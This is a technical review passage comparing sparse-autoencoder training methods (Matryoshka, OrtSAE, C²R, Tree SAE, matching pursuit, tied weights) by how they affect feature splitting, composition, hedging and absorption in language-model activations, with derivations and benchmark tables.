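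The inner level also discourages splitting. Suppose ten punctuation marks each make up 1% of tokens, and the inner level has only one latent for them. A general latent leaves an average squared error of 0.10, while a latent for a single mark leaves 0.18 because it doesn't help reconstruct the other nine.

Nested training also discourages composition, for a similar reason. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, an inner level of 200 latents can represent every colour and every shape, but only 2% of the 10,000 combinations. The outer level might have room for a "red triangle" latent, but the "red" and "triangle" latents would still have to fire for the inner reconstruction, so the combined latent would do little to reduce activity.

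This protection works only between levels. If a parent's latent and its child's latent are added at the same level, they contribute to the same reconstructions, and absorption lowers the loss as it would in an ordinary SAE. In the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, 34,816 of the 65,536 latents contributed only to the largest reconstruction. Rare general concepts whose latents are in that group have no protection against absorption.

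### Results on language models

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic tree of features. The nested SAE recovered parents and children with only slight overlap, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the parents. They then returned to the model trained on children's stories, where the latent for girls and women had stopped firing on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent without such gaps and also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

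The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The nested sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and training took 500 million tokens. The researchers trained one SAE at each of five L0 values from 20 to 320. For comparison they used SAEs of six other types, with the same training data in the same order. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | Failure it bears on |
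|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption score for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 | Absorption only |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 | Splitting, though absorption can raise the count |
| Average maximum cosine similarity of decoder directions | Substantially lower | Higher | Composition, splitting and absorption together |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% | None |

The fall in absorption is large and consistent with the argument from the loss. The evidence on splitting is weaker, because the BatchTopK SAE absorbed so much that some of its three latents per letter may reflect absorption rather than splitting. Both scores also come only from first-letter concepts.

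No score in the table measures composition alone, and the lower cosine similarity could come entirely from reduced absorption. Bussmann and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of SAEs with up to 36,864 latents. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions and 55% in the BatchTopK SAE's. This confirms that the nested latents share fewer parts, but reduced absorption could again be the whole cause. Only a test with labelled parts could show whether composition became rarer.

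The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because the nested loss rules out some of the ways an ordinary SAE lowers its error. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the others. Training took about 50% longer with five levels.

Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. As width increased, nearly all scores for the Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved, while scores for other types of SAE often fell. Some of these scores, such as SCR and TPP, are unreliable.

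Nesting made little difference on models trained only on chess or Othello games. Bussmann and colleagues measured how well the latents matched known properties of the board. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types at an L0 below 150 and somewhat worse above it. The activations had only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is high, and the researchers gave more weight to the results on Gemma.

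### Hedging in the inner levels

Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each inner level is a narrow dictionary. The smallest level in the Gemma experiment had only 2,048 latents.

An inner level differs from a separate narrow SAE, though, because its latents also contribute to the larger reconstructions, where the features missing from the inner level have their own latents. One can work out the difference for a small example from Chanin and colleagues. A parent feature is present on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children is present on 15% of those inputs. The inner level has one latent and the full dictionary has four.

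Let $r$ be the amount of each child's direction in the parent latent's decoder. Leave out the sparsity penalty, and suppose every latent fires at strength 1 when its own feature is present. On inputs with the parent, the inner level's average error from each child is

$$0.15(1-r)^2 + 0.85r^2$$

which is smallest at $r = 0.15$. In the full dictionary, the mixture only does harm. The children's latents can cancel part of it by subtracting a little of one another's directions, which leaves an error of about $0.65r^2$ per child. If the inner level's loss has weight $\beta$ and the full dictionary's has weight 1, the best mixture is

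$$r \approx \frac{0.15\,\beta}{\beta + 0.65}$$

A separate narrow SAE would have $r = 0.15$, and a standard Matryoshka SAE with $\beta = 1$ has $r = 0.09$. The larger level therefore removes only some of the hedging.

In a language-model experiment, Bussmann and colleagues blocked the larger reconstructions from influencing the latents of the smaller ones, so that the innermost level trained purely as a narrow dictionary. Absorption improved at low L0, but sparse probing, SCR and the model's predictions got worse. This is some evidence of more hedging, although the results may also have worsened because the latents could no longer adjust to one another.

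### Weighting the levels

Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the encoder direction of the parent's latent, and absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues proposed to play the two errors off against each other by giving each level's loss its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\sum_{m} \beta_m \left( \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right) + \alpha R$$

This is called a balance Matryoshka SAE. If all weights are 1, it is a standard Matryoshka SAE, and if only the outermost weight is above 0, it is an ordinary SAE.

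In the example with three equally common children, the ordinary SAE absorbed the parent. When the inner level trained without influence from the outer one, its latent hedged. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner level, the two errors nearly cancelled and the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. Training started from the correct dictionary, so the experiment shows that the weighted loss keeps an SAE close to that dictionary, but not that training would reach it from a random start.

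Chanin and colleagues then had the children appear at different rates, on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs. At the best weight they found, 0.17, the parent's latent still hedged slightly with the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest.

The loss explains why no single weight works here. Under an L1 penalty, the calculation for the comma gives a best absorbed share of

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda(1+\beta)}{2\beta}$$

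up to a maximum of 1. This doesn't depend on how often the child occurs, because both the saving in activity and the extra error arise only when the child is present. Hedging does depend on it, since the inner level gains more by mixing in a common child than a rare one. A weight that balances the two errors for one child will therefore leave too much hedging for more common children and too much absorption for rarer ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for individual latents, but they leave this to future work.

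### The sweep on Gemma

To see whether weighting helps on a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained BatchTopK versions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens and an L0 of 40. The levels had 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The largest level had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was that of the next larger level times a constant multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from the smallest level to the largest are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. For each multiplier, they trained ten SAEs from different random starting points, far more than usual.

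A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and it still did well on absorption. The probing and splitting results are more convincing, given the problems with TPP.

SCR instead improved at higher multipliers, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why. Hedging may raise SCR scores, as the synthetic oracle results suggested, which would explain the improvement as the inner levels gain weight. But SCR should then also have risen when Bussmann and colleagues cut the inner levels off from the outer ones, and it fell. An SCR score is therefore weak evidence for or against any particular weight.

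Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried weighting each level by the number of latents it added, but decided against it because the SAE did worse on absorption and SCR than with equal weights. For their five levels, this rule amounts to a multiplier of roughly 0.5, so their result doesn't contradict a best value near 0.75. The inner levels may have had too little weight.

The best number of levels is less clear. In tests by Bussmann and colleagues, three levels gave more absorption than five. Ten gave slightly less, but made latents harder to interpret and the model's predictions worse. In Chanin's audit, most benchmark scores failed to distinguish between four Matryoshka versions that had from one to four levels.

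### Do two cancelled errors make a correct latent?

When a parent latent has a single child, hedging and absorption can cancel in the encoder. If hedging adds 0.04 of the comma direction to a punctuation latent's encoder and absorption removes 0.04, the encoder contains none of that direction. The latent then responds only to punctuation, and detects it as well as a latent with neither error.

In the decoder, absorption can't cancel hedging, because it doesn't change the parent's decoder direction. That direction becomes cleaner only because a lower weight on the inner level reduces hedging. By the formula above, a weight of 0.25 reduces the amount of each child mixed into it from 0.09 to 0.04. Any part of the parent's direction that the child's latent has absorbed also stays in the child's decoder. A balanced latent can therefore be better for detection than for steering.

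When a parent latent has many children, its errors can also average to zero even though it is wrong for each child. Suppose the encoder of an "animal" latent contains 0.1 of "dog" and −0.1 of "axolotl". The average is zero, but the latent fires too strongly on dogs and too weakly on axolotls. The second error would barely affect a benchmark score averaged over many tokens, because axolotls are rare. Finding such errors requires a separate probe direction for each child.

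The training loss doesn't indicate when the balance is right. Chanin and colleagues chose the weight in the small examples by comparing the latents with the known features, and on Gemma they relied on benchmark scores. A user without labels for the relevant concepts can't tell whether a multiplier of 0.75 is suitable, and the best value may well differ for another layer, width or L0.

### Does nesting impose a hierarchy?

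The nested loss favours latents that reduce the error most when few are available. These latents often represent general concepts, but the concepts may just be common ones. A later latent also isn't necessarily a child of any earlier one. *Tree SAE* points out that Matryoshka SAEs don't show which latents are parents of which. The order of the latents is evidence of how useful they are in a small dictionary, but any parent-child relation needs separate evidence.

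An inner level can also learn a general latent when the model has no corresponding general feature. Suppose two features with orthogonal directions are each present on 10% of inputs and occur together on 5%. If the inner level has one latent for them, a latent for either feature alone leaves an average squared error of 0.10, while one that points along their sum leaves 0.05. Someone who reads the texts on which this latent fires may see a plausible broad concept, although it is only a mixture of two narrower ones. The larger levels weaken the incentive to mix the features, as in the calculation for hedging, but don't remove it.

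In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found another distortion using synthetic data. They used 20 features, with 11 parents and nine children of three of those parents, and varied the similarity between the directions of features on the same level. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents but preserved the similarities within a level. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but its latents for siblings pointed partly away from each other when the true features didn't.

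Hedging would produce this pattern, because if the parent's latent already contains a little of each child, a child's latent has to subtract the parts that belong to its siblings. The average maximum cosine similarity can't detect the problem because it ignores negative similarities. Anyone interpreting the angles between sibling latents in a Matryoshka SAE should first compare them with the angles between probe directions.

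Matryoshka SAEs led the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, possibly in part because of the sizes of their levels. The smallest level had 128 latents, one for each family tree in the data, and the roots of these trees are also the 128 most common features. The ranking held in a version with deeper trees, but that version also had 128 roots. The result is good evidence that nesting helps when the data have a hierarchy and the levels roughly fit it. It is weaker evidence that nesting helps in a language model, where nobody knows how many general features there are.

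In the same experiments, many latents in the Matryoshka SAEs almost stopped firing at low L0. The usual remedy adds a loss term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses. This is a poor target for latents in the inner levels, because those levels have much larger reconstruction errors. Giving each level its own version of the term reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

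Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, also object to nesting because every level reuses the earliest latents, so an error in one of them enters all the larger reconstructions. They instead train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, much like a meta-SAE, but train the two together. The latents for "truck" and "jeep" can then share a second-level latent for "vehicle", which makes their relation explicit. In tests on the image representations of three multimodal models, this method produced more coherent groups of concepts than existing SAEs did.

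This approach could recover a general category after it has split, if the specific latents still share its direction. It is less suited to preventing absorption, because no small dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so nothing penalises a general latent for failing to activate. Zhao and colleagues also claim only that their theoretical argument identifies a possible weakness of Matryoshka SAEs, not that these SAEs always fail.

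### Distilling a core of general latents

The nested loss selects general latents by how much they help reconstruction, which doesn't show whether the language model uses them. Martin-Linares and Ling, in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add a selection step that takes the model's predictions into account. They began with a published Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and repeated the following cycle:

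1. For each latent in the smallest level, multiply its activation by the rate at which the model's next-token loss changes along its decoder direction. Take the absolute value, and use the 99th percentile over many tokens as the latent's score.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Start a new Matryoshka SAE, copy in the encoder directions of the core and freeze them. Give everything else, including the core's biases and decoder directions, new starting values.
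4. Train this SAE with the core included in every level, then select again.

The researchers ran seven cycles and kept the 197 latents selected in both of the last two. They then trained new SAEs around this fixed core at L0 settings from 20 to 640. These SAEs did better than standard Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and RAVEL, but their latents were much harder to interpret automatically at the lowest L0 values.

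The frozen encoder directions may be one reason for the lower absorption. In an L1 SAE, a punctuation latent stops firing on commas only if its encoder gains a negative comma component, which can't happen when its direction is frozen. In a BatchTopK SAE, the latent can also stop firing because other latents with higher activations fill the sparsity limit, but in the main version the core was exempt from that limit. This exemption also raises the total number of active latents, which makes the comparison with standard SAEs less fair. Martin-Linares and Ling saw similar trends when they applied the limit to the core as well.

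The control was an SAE trained with 197 random core directions. Its core almost stopped firing during training, whereas the distilled core stayed in use. The distilled directions are clearly better than random ones, but random directions are a weak baseline. A more informative control would freeze 197 latents from the original Matryoshka SAE, chosen after a single cycle or by how often they fire. Without it, one can't tell whether the six further cycles, which account for most of the extra compute, were worthwhile.

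The selection also depends on the L0 used during the cycles. Martin-Linares and Ling compared settings over four cycles and found that many latents stayed in the core from one cycle to the next at an L0 of 160 or 320, but few did at an L0 between 20 and 80. At 640, training broke down after the first cycle. They used 320 for the full procedure, so the 197 latents are the ones that recur at that setting.

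Distillation does not address hedging directly. A latent that has mixed in a correlated feature can still strongly affect the model's predictions and be selected for the core. Once its encoder direction is frozen, later training can change when the latent activates and what it writes back, but can't remove the correlated feature from that direction.

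## Other changes to training, and which failure each one addresses

Nested training changes what the latents have to reconstruct. Other methods keep a single reconstruction and add a penalty on the latents, or change how the encoder determines which latents fire. Most are meant to reduce absorption or composition, and hedging has received much less attention.

### Penalising similar decoder directions

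Latents that result from splitting, composition or absorption often have decoder directions close to another latent's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore added a penalty on closeness to the training loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Only each latent's nearest neighbour counts. Comparing all 65,536 latents with each other at every step would be slow, so training randomly splits them into eight new groups each time and compares latents only within a group. Any two latents share a group on about one step in eight.

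In the earlier examples, the parent has direction $u$ and the child has direction $v$. An absorbing latent $u + v$ has a similarity of 0.71 to its parent's latent, so each of the two adds 0.5 to the sum. If the child's latent no longer includes the parent's direction, these contributions disappear, but the parent's latent has to fire again on the child's inputs. The weight of the penalty determines whether the lower similarity outweighs the extra firing.

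At an L0 of 70 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, absorption fell by 65%. The results were similar on layer 20 of two models:

| Model | SAE | Similarity to nearest latent | Absorption | Decoder variance a meta-SAE explains | Activation variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.461 | 0.769 |
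| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.316 | 0.762 |

The fall in absorption is good evidence because the penalty doesn't act directly on the absorption score. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but reconstructed less accurately.

The evidence on composition is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues measured it with a meta-SAE that had a quarter as many latents as the SAE. Such a meta-SAE could explain about 25% of the variance in the decoder directions by copying a quarter of them exactly, even if no two latents shared a part. The OrtSAE scores are not far above that level, but a penalty that forces directions apart will lower this score whatever the latents represent. The penalty also has no effect on combinations that share no part, which is why a similar one failed in the small experiment with two pairs of features.

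The paper also reports that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features. This means that 9% of its latents had no counterpart with a similarity of 0.2 or more in a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK. Some of these latents may be features that the BatchTopK SAE missed, and others may be directions that the penalty pushed away from the true features. Stitching these latents into the BatchTopK SAE and measuring the error would help distinguish the two.

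Korznikov and colleagues name hedging as a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. Their own method has no narrow inner level to make hedging worse, but its penalty does not remove hedging, because a hedged latent $u + 0.24v$ has no close neighbour if $v$ has no latent. Even two latents that hedge with the same missing feature have a similarity of only about 0.05, less than the 0.09 expected between a random direction and its nearest neighbour in a dictionary of this size.

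### Features that really overlap

If a model's own directions for "December" and "Christmas" point partly the same way, a penalty on similarity pushes the latents away from the correct directions. It distorts rare features more than common ones, because moving two latents apart worsens the reconstruction every time one of them fires, while the penalty is the same however often they fire.

Suppose two features of strength 1 have a similarity of 0.5 and never occur together, and each has its own latent, which fires alone. With OrtSAE's penalty weight of 0.25, its eight groups and 65,536 latents, the loss is lowest when the two latents have a similarity of 0.49 if each feature is present on one token in ten thousand. If each is present on one in a million, that similarity falls to about 0.18. Real activations have a different scale, so these rates are only illustrative, but the penalty should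 always distort mainly the rare features.

A later comparison in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits this reasoning. In it, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with 0.06% of BatchTopK's. The average similarity between an OrtSAE latent and its nearest neighbour was also suspiciously low, at 0.11. That is close to the value for random directions, which leaves little room for real overlap.

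Two other papers use different versions of the penalty. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared similarity of every pair of latents. For directions of unit length, this sum has a fixed minimum, and a dictionary made of many exact copies of one set of orthogonal directions reaches it. The penalty therefore does little to prevent near-duplicates as such. It works against dictionaries in which many latents lean in one common direction, so it may be better suited to an L0 that is too low, where one frequent feature leaks into much of the dictionary.

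*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead pushes the encoder direction of one latent and the decoder direction of another towards a right angle. The aim is to avoid duplicates, such as several latents for "dog". It can't detect absorption, because the absorbing pair already meets the condition. With the parent's encoder $u - \delta v$ and the child's decoder $v + \delta u$,

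$$(u - \delta v)\cdot(v + \delta u) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

for every degree of absorption $\delta$.

### Asking for the same latent across inputs

An L1 penalty treats each input separately. If a concept is present at strength 1 on 100 inputs, the penalty is 100 whether one latent fires on all of them or two latents fire on 50 each. Jin and colleagues instead penalize each latent by the square root of its summed squared activations across the batch. The penalty is then $\sqrt{100} = 10$ for one latent and $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$ for two, so splitting the concept increases it.

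Applied to every pair of latents, this would merge unrelated concepts. C²R therefore applies it only to each latent $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j(i)$, and weights it by their squared similarity $\rho_i^2$, with negative similarities set to zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^2\Big(\lVert z_i\rVert + \lVert z_{j(i)}\rVert\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations across the batch. The main experiment again used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 65,536 latents. These are averages over five training runs at an L0 of 100, with 95% confidence intervals:

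| SAE | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Similarity to nearest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.096 ± 0.072 | 0.333 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.058 ± 0.022 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.038 ± 0.024 | 0.099 |

C²R clearly reduced absorption compared with BatchTopK, without making the language model worse at predicting text. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the noise. On Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 0.147 to 0.041 in single runs. On Qwen3-8B, which had little absorption to begin with, it fell from 0.007 to 0.002.

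The title also says that C²R reduces splitting, but the evidence for that is thin. An average of 1.038 latents per letter is about one extra latent across all 26 letters, and 1.096 is about two and a half extra, with overlapping intervals. On Qwen3-8B, all four types of SAE compared used exactly 29 latents for the 26 letters. Bussmann and colleagues had found three latents per letter in a BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40, so a sparser setting would have given C²R more splitting to reduce.

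Jin and colleagues measured composition by the average maximum cosine similarity, which their penalty pushes down, so a lower score was almost guaranteed.

### Do splitting and absorption have one cause?

Jin and colleagues argue that both failures stem from ordinary sparsity terms being computed separately for each input, so nothing makes the SAE use the same latent for the same concept across inputs. They support this with a proof for two latents.

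The proof is weaker than it first appears. Take a batch in which the parent is present alone on 20 inputs and with its child on 5, and let the child's latent absorb a share $\delta$ of the parent. The sum of the two norms is 7.24 with no absorption, 7.63 with full absorption, and 7.07 at $\delta = 1/3$. The norms therefore favour partial absorption. In general, their minimum lies at

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

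where $A$ is the parent's summed squared activation on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the child's. Jin and colleagues measured a median ratio of about 82 in their SAEs, which puts the minimum at 10% absorption. They report that their condition holds for 88.1% of absorbing pairs. These are the pairs already past the minimum, where the norms do push absorption down.

For splitting, the norms alone can favour the wrong dictionary. With 50 commas, 40 periods and 10 question marks, the activation norms of three specific latents with unit-length decoder directions add up to 23.4. If a punctuation latent takes over the general direction from the specific latents, the sum rises to 26.6. Only the weight $\rho^2$ favours this second dictionary, because it is zero when all four directions are at right angles.

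Much of C²R's benefit therefore seems to come from pushing decoder directions apart, as in OrtSAE, with a strength that depends on how active the latents are. An experiment in the paper supports this. Removing the similarity weight raised the average similarity to the nearest latent to 0.43, above the 0.33 of a plain BatchTopK SAE. It also increased the number of latents per letter and made the model's predictions much worse. Making the strength depend on activity may still help protect rare latents, since only 0.9% of C²R's latents never fired, far fewer than in OrtSAE.

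The claim that splitting and absorption have one root cause is partly right, because sparsity on single inputs contributes to both. But the specific latents in a split appear mainly because of the reconstruction term, and the random latents that Makelov and colleagues placed on two clouds of points had no parent latent to suppress. Shi and colleagues also treat splitting and absorption as separate failures. In the two-latent proof, the parent's latent keeps firing on its own inputs even at $\delta = 1$, so the proof covers full absorption but not the loss of a concept's general latent.

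### Learning parents and children

*Tree SAE* arranges latents in two or four levels. A latent may have one explicit parent from an earlier level, and it can then fire only when that parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the latents up to each level have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. During training, latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens are reassigned to new parents, preferably ones with a lot of error left per child.

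The rule on firing directly addresses absorption. If the comma latent is a child of the punctuation latent, silencing the punctuation latent would silence the comma latent too, so full absorption between them is impossible. Partial absorption is still possible, since the child can fire whenever the parent's activation is above zero. The rule applies only to pairs in the tree, so a comma latent with a different parent, or with none, can still absorb punctuation.

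Allowing each latent only one parent is a poor fit for composition. If the "triangle" latent becomes a child of "red", it can fire only on red triangles, and the SAE needs other latents for blue and green ones. The tree would then have created the combinations it was meant to avoid. The first level of a four-level tree also has only 1,536 latents, so it would probably hedge for the same reason as the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE, though *Tree SAE* includes no test for this.

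The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and about 24,000 latents. Tree SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs, and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. They had better reconstruction than both. Their decoder directions were less similar than those of TopK SAEs but slightly more similar than those of Matryoshka SAEs. The splitting test counted a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score was above 0.4, which could leave out the most thoroughly split concepts.

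The links between parent and child latents need checking. One parent latent fired on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children fired on more specific expressions of time, but a third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the parent was only weakly active. Another latent had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of all tokens, so almost any latent could appear to be its child.

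*Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition. It trains a probe to predict when the child's latent fires, and requires the parent's and child's latents to be among the five whose decoder directions are most similar to the probe's. Far more pairs met this condition in Tree SAEs than in other types. But the probe is trained on when the child's latent fires, so a pair can pass even if that latent is hedged or composed. The paper also reports that some pairs in the tree still fail the condition, and that Tree SAEs have many latents that never fire.

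### Picking latents one after another

Ordinary encoders compute all latents at once. A matching-pursuit SAE, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, picks them in turn:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest product with the remainder.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

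After each subtraction, the remainder is at right angles to the latent just picked. This suits a hierarchy in which parents are orthogonal to their children but siblings may overlap. A Matryoshka SAE distorted the angles between siblings on the synthetic data. On the same data, the matching-pursuit SAE preserved those angles and still kept parents apart from children, as long as the siblings' overlap was low or moderate.

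This success didn't carry over to the language model GPT-2 Small, where *Tree SAE* found more splitting and absorption in matching-pursuit SAEs than in TopK SAEs. The matching-pursuit SAEs' decoder directions were also more similar to one another.

The loss may explain this. On an input $u + v$, a latent along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ has an inner product of 1.41 with the activation, while $u$ and $v$ each have an inner product of 1. The encoder therefore picks the combined latent first, which leaves nothing for the parent's latent to explain. The absorbing dictionary needs one step where the faithful one needs two, so it has a step left for something else. The extra step doesn't help if there are already enough steps for every feature present, as there may have been in the synthetic data, but in a language model steps are probably always scarce. The same reasoning applies to "red triangle".

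Hedging should also persist under matching pursuit. With a single step and a single latent, matching pursuit computes nearly the same thing as the tied SAE in the hedging derivation, whose best latent was a mixture of features.

Synthetic benchmarks give another reason for caution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions that their 16,384 features had to share. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but their latents matched the true features less well. Every other type of SAE explained less of the variance.

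On image models, matching pursuit gave better reconstruction at the same sparsity. In CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in one space, it also produced more latents that respond to both, whereas ordinary SAEs tended to have separate latents for each. This could mean less splitting of concepts by medium. But the measure only shows how a latent's activity divides between pictures and captions, so a latent that responds to unrelated things in each would also score well. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents matching pursuit as a tool for studying hierarchical features and doesn't claim that it is a better SAE in general.

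### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In L1 SAEs, absorption depends on the parent's latent having an encoder $u - \delta v$ and a decoder $u$. A simple remedy is to force the encoder and decoder to have the same direction. The parent's latent then fires on every input that contains $u$, so there is no benefit to the child's latent also writing $u$.

Chanin and colleagues tried this on the four synthetic features that had shown absorption, and the tied SAE recovered all four. It also recovered ten features in nine dimensions, though its reconstruction was no longer perfect. They tested the idea only on small examples like these and expected a higher reconstruction error in a language model.

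Zhang, Lin and colleagues observed that tying is a less reliable remedy in a TopK SAE, because other latents with higher values can still keep the parent's latent out of the top k.

Tying the encoder and decoder weights doesn't prevent hedging either, since the derivation of hedging assumed tied weights. Composition doesn't depend on the asymmetry that tying removes, because a "red triangle" latent can have the same direction in its encoder and decoder.

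### Repair without retraining

If a concept is spread over a few latents, retraining the dictionary may not be necessary, because one can read the existing latents as a group. For example, one can count the concept as present when any of them fires, or train a k-sparse probe on them. This works for a split such as "l" and "L", and for absorption if the group includes the child latents that fire where the parent latent fails to. It becomes impractical when a hundred latents each cover 1% of the concept, and each added latent introduces its own false positives.

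Editing latents takes more care than reading them, because setting the comma latent to zero removes the comma along with the general punctuation direction. To remove only the general direction, one can subtract it from the comma latent's output.

A meta-SAE can do this for many latents at once. Leask and colleagues built theirs to show that latents have parts, but one can also use the parts to re-describe an activation. If latent $i$ fires at strength $f_i$ and contains an amount $c_{im}$ of part $m$, the total amount of that part is

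$$g_m = \sum_i f_i\, c_{im}$$

A punctuation part would then be active on commas, periods and question marks, even if no general punctuation latent exists. When a child latent has absorbed its parent, the child would supply the parent's missing activation. But in GPT-2 Small, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the rest of each latent has to be kept too.

This repair makes a hedged latent more misleading. If a Christmas latent contains 0.29 of the December feature, the sum includes some of the December feature for every text about Christmas, even when that feature is inactive.

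When the concept is known and labels are available, a supervised probe is usually the better choice. On the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, probes had an average precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.97, while for SAEs a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision. A probe doesn't have to share a limited set of latents with other concepts, so it avoids the pressures behind all four failures. It can still learn a correlated feature from its training examples, so these should include cases where only one of the two is present. The main reason to train an SAE is that it can find concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do.

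### Methods against the four failures

The table lists the changes to training, with the kind of evidence in brackets. "Similarity only" means the evidence is that decoder directions became more or less alike, which doesn't establish a change in composition.

| Method | Splitting | Composition | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Probably improved (language models, first letters) | Unclear (similarity only) | Worsened (small synthetic examples, derivation) | Improved (language models) |
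| OrtSAE | No clear change (language models, first letters) | Unclear (similarity only) | Not tested | Improved (language models) |
| C²R | No clear change (language models, first letters) | Unclear (similarity only) | Not tested | Improved (language models) |
| Tree SAE | Improved (GPT-2 Small, first letters) | Unclear (similarity only) | Not tested | Improved (GPT-2 Small) |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Worsened (GPT-2 Small, first letters) | Possibly worsened (similarity only) | Not tested | Improved (synthetic data), worsened (GPT-2 Small) |
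| Tied weights | Not tested | Not tested | Not removed (derivation) | Improved (small synthetic examples, L1 only) |
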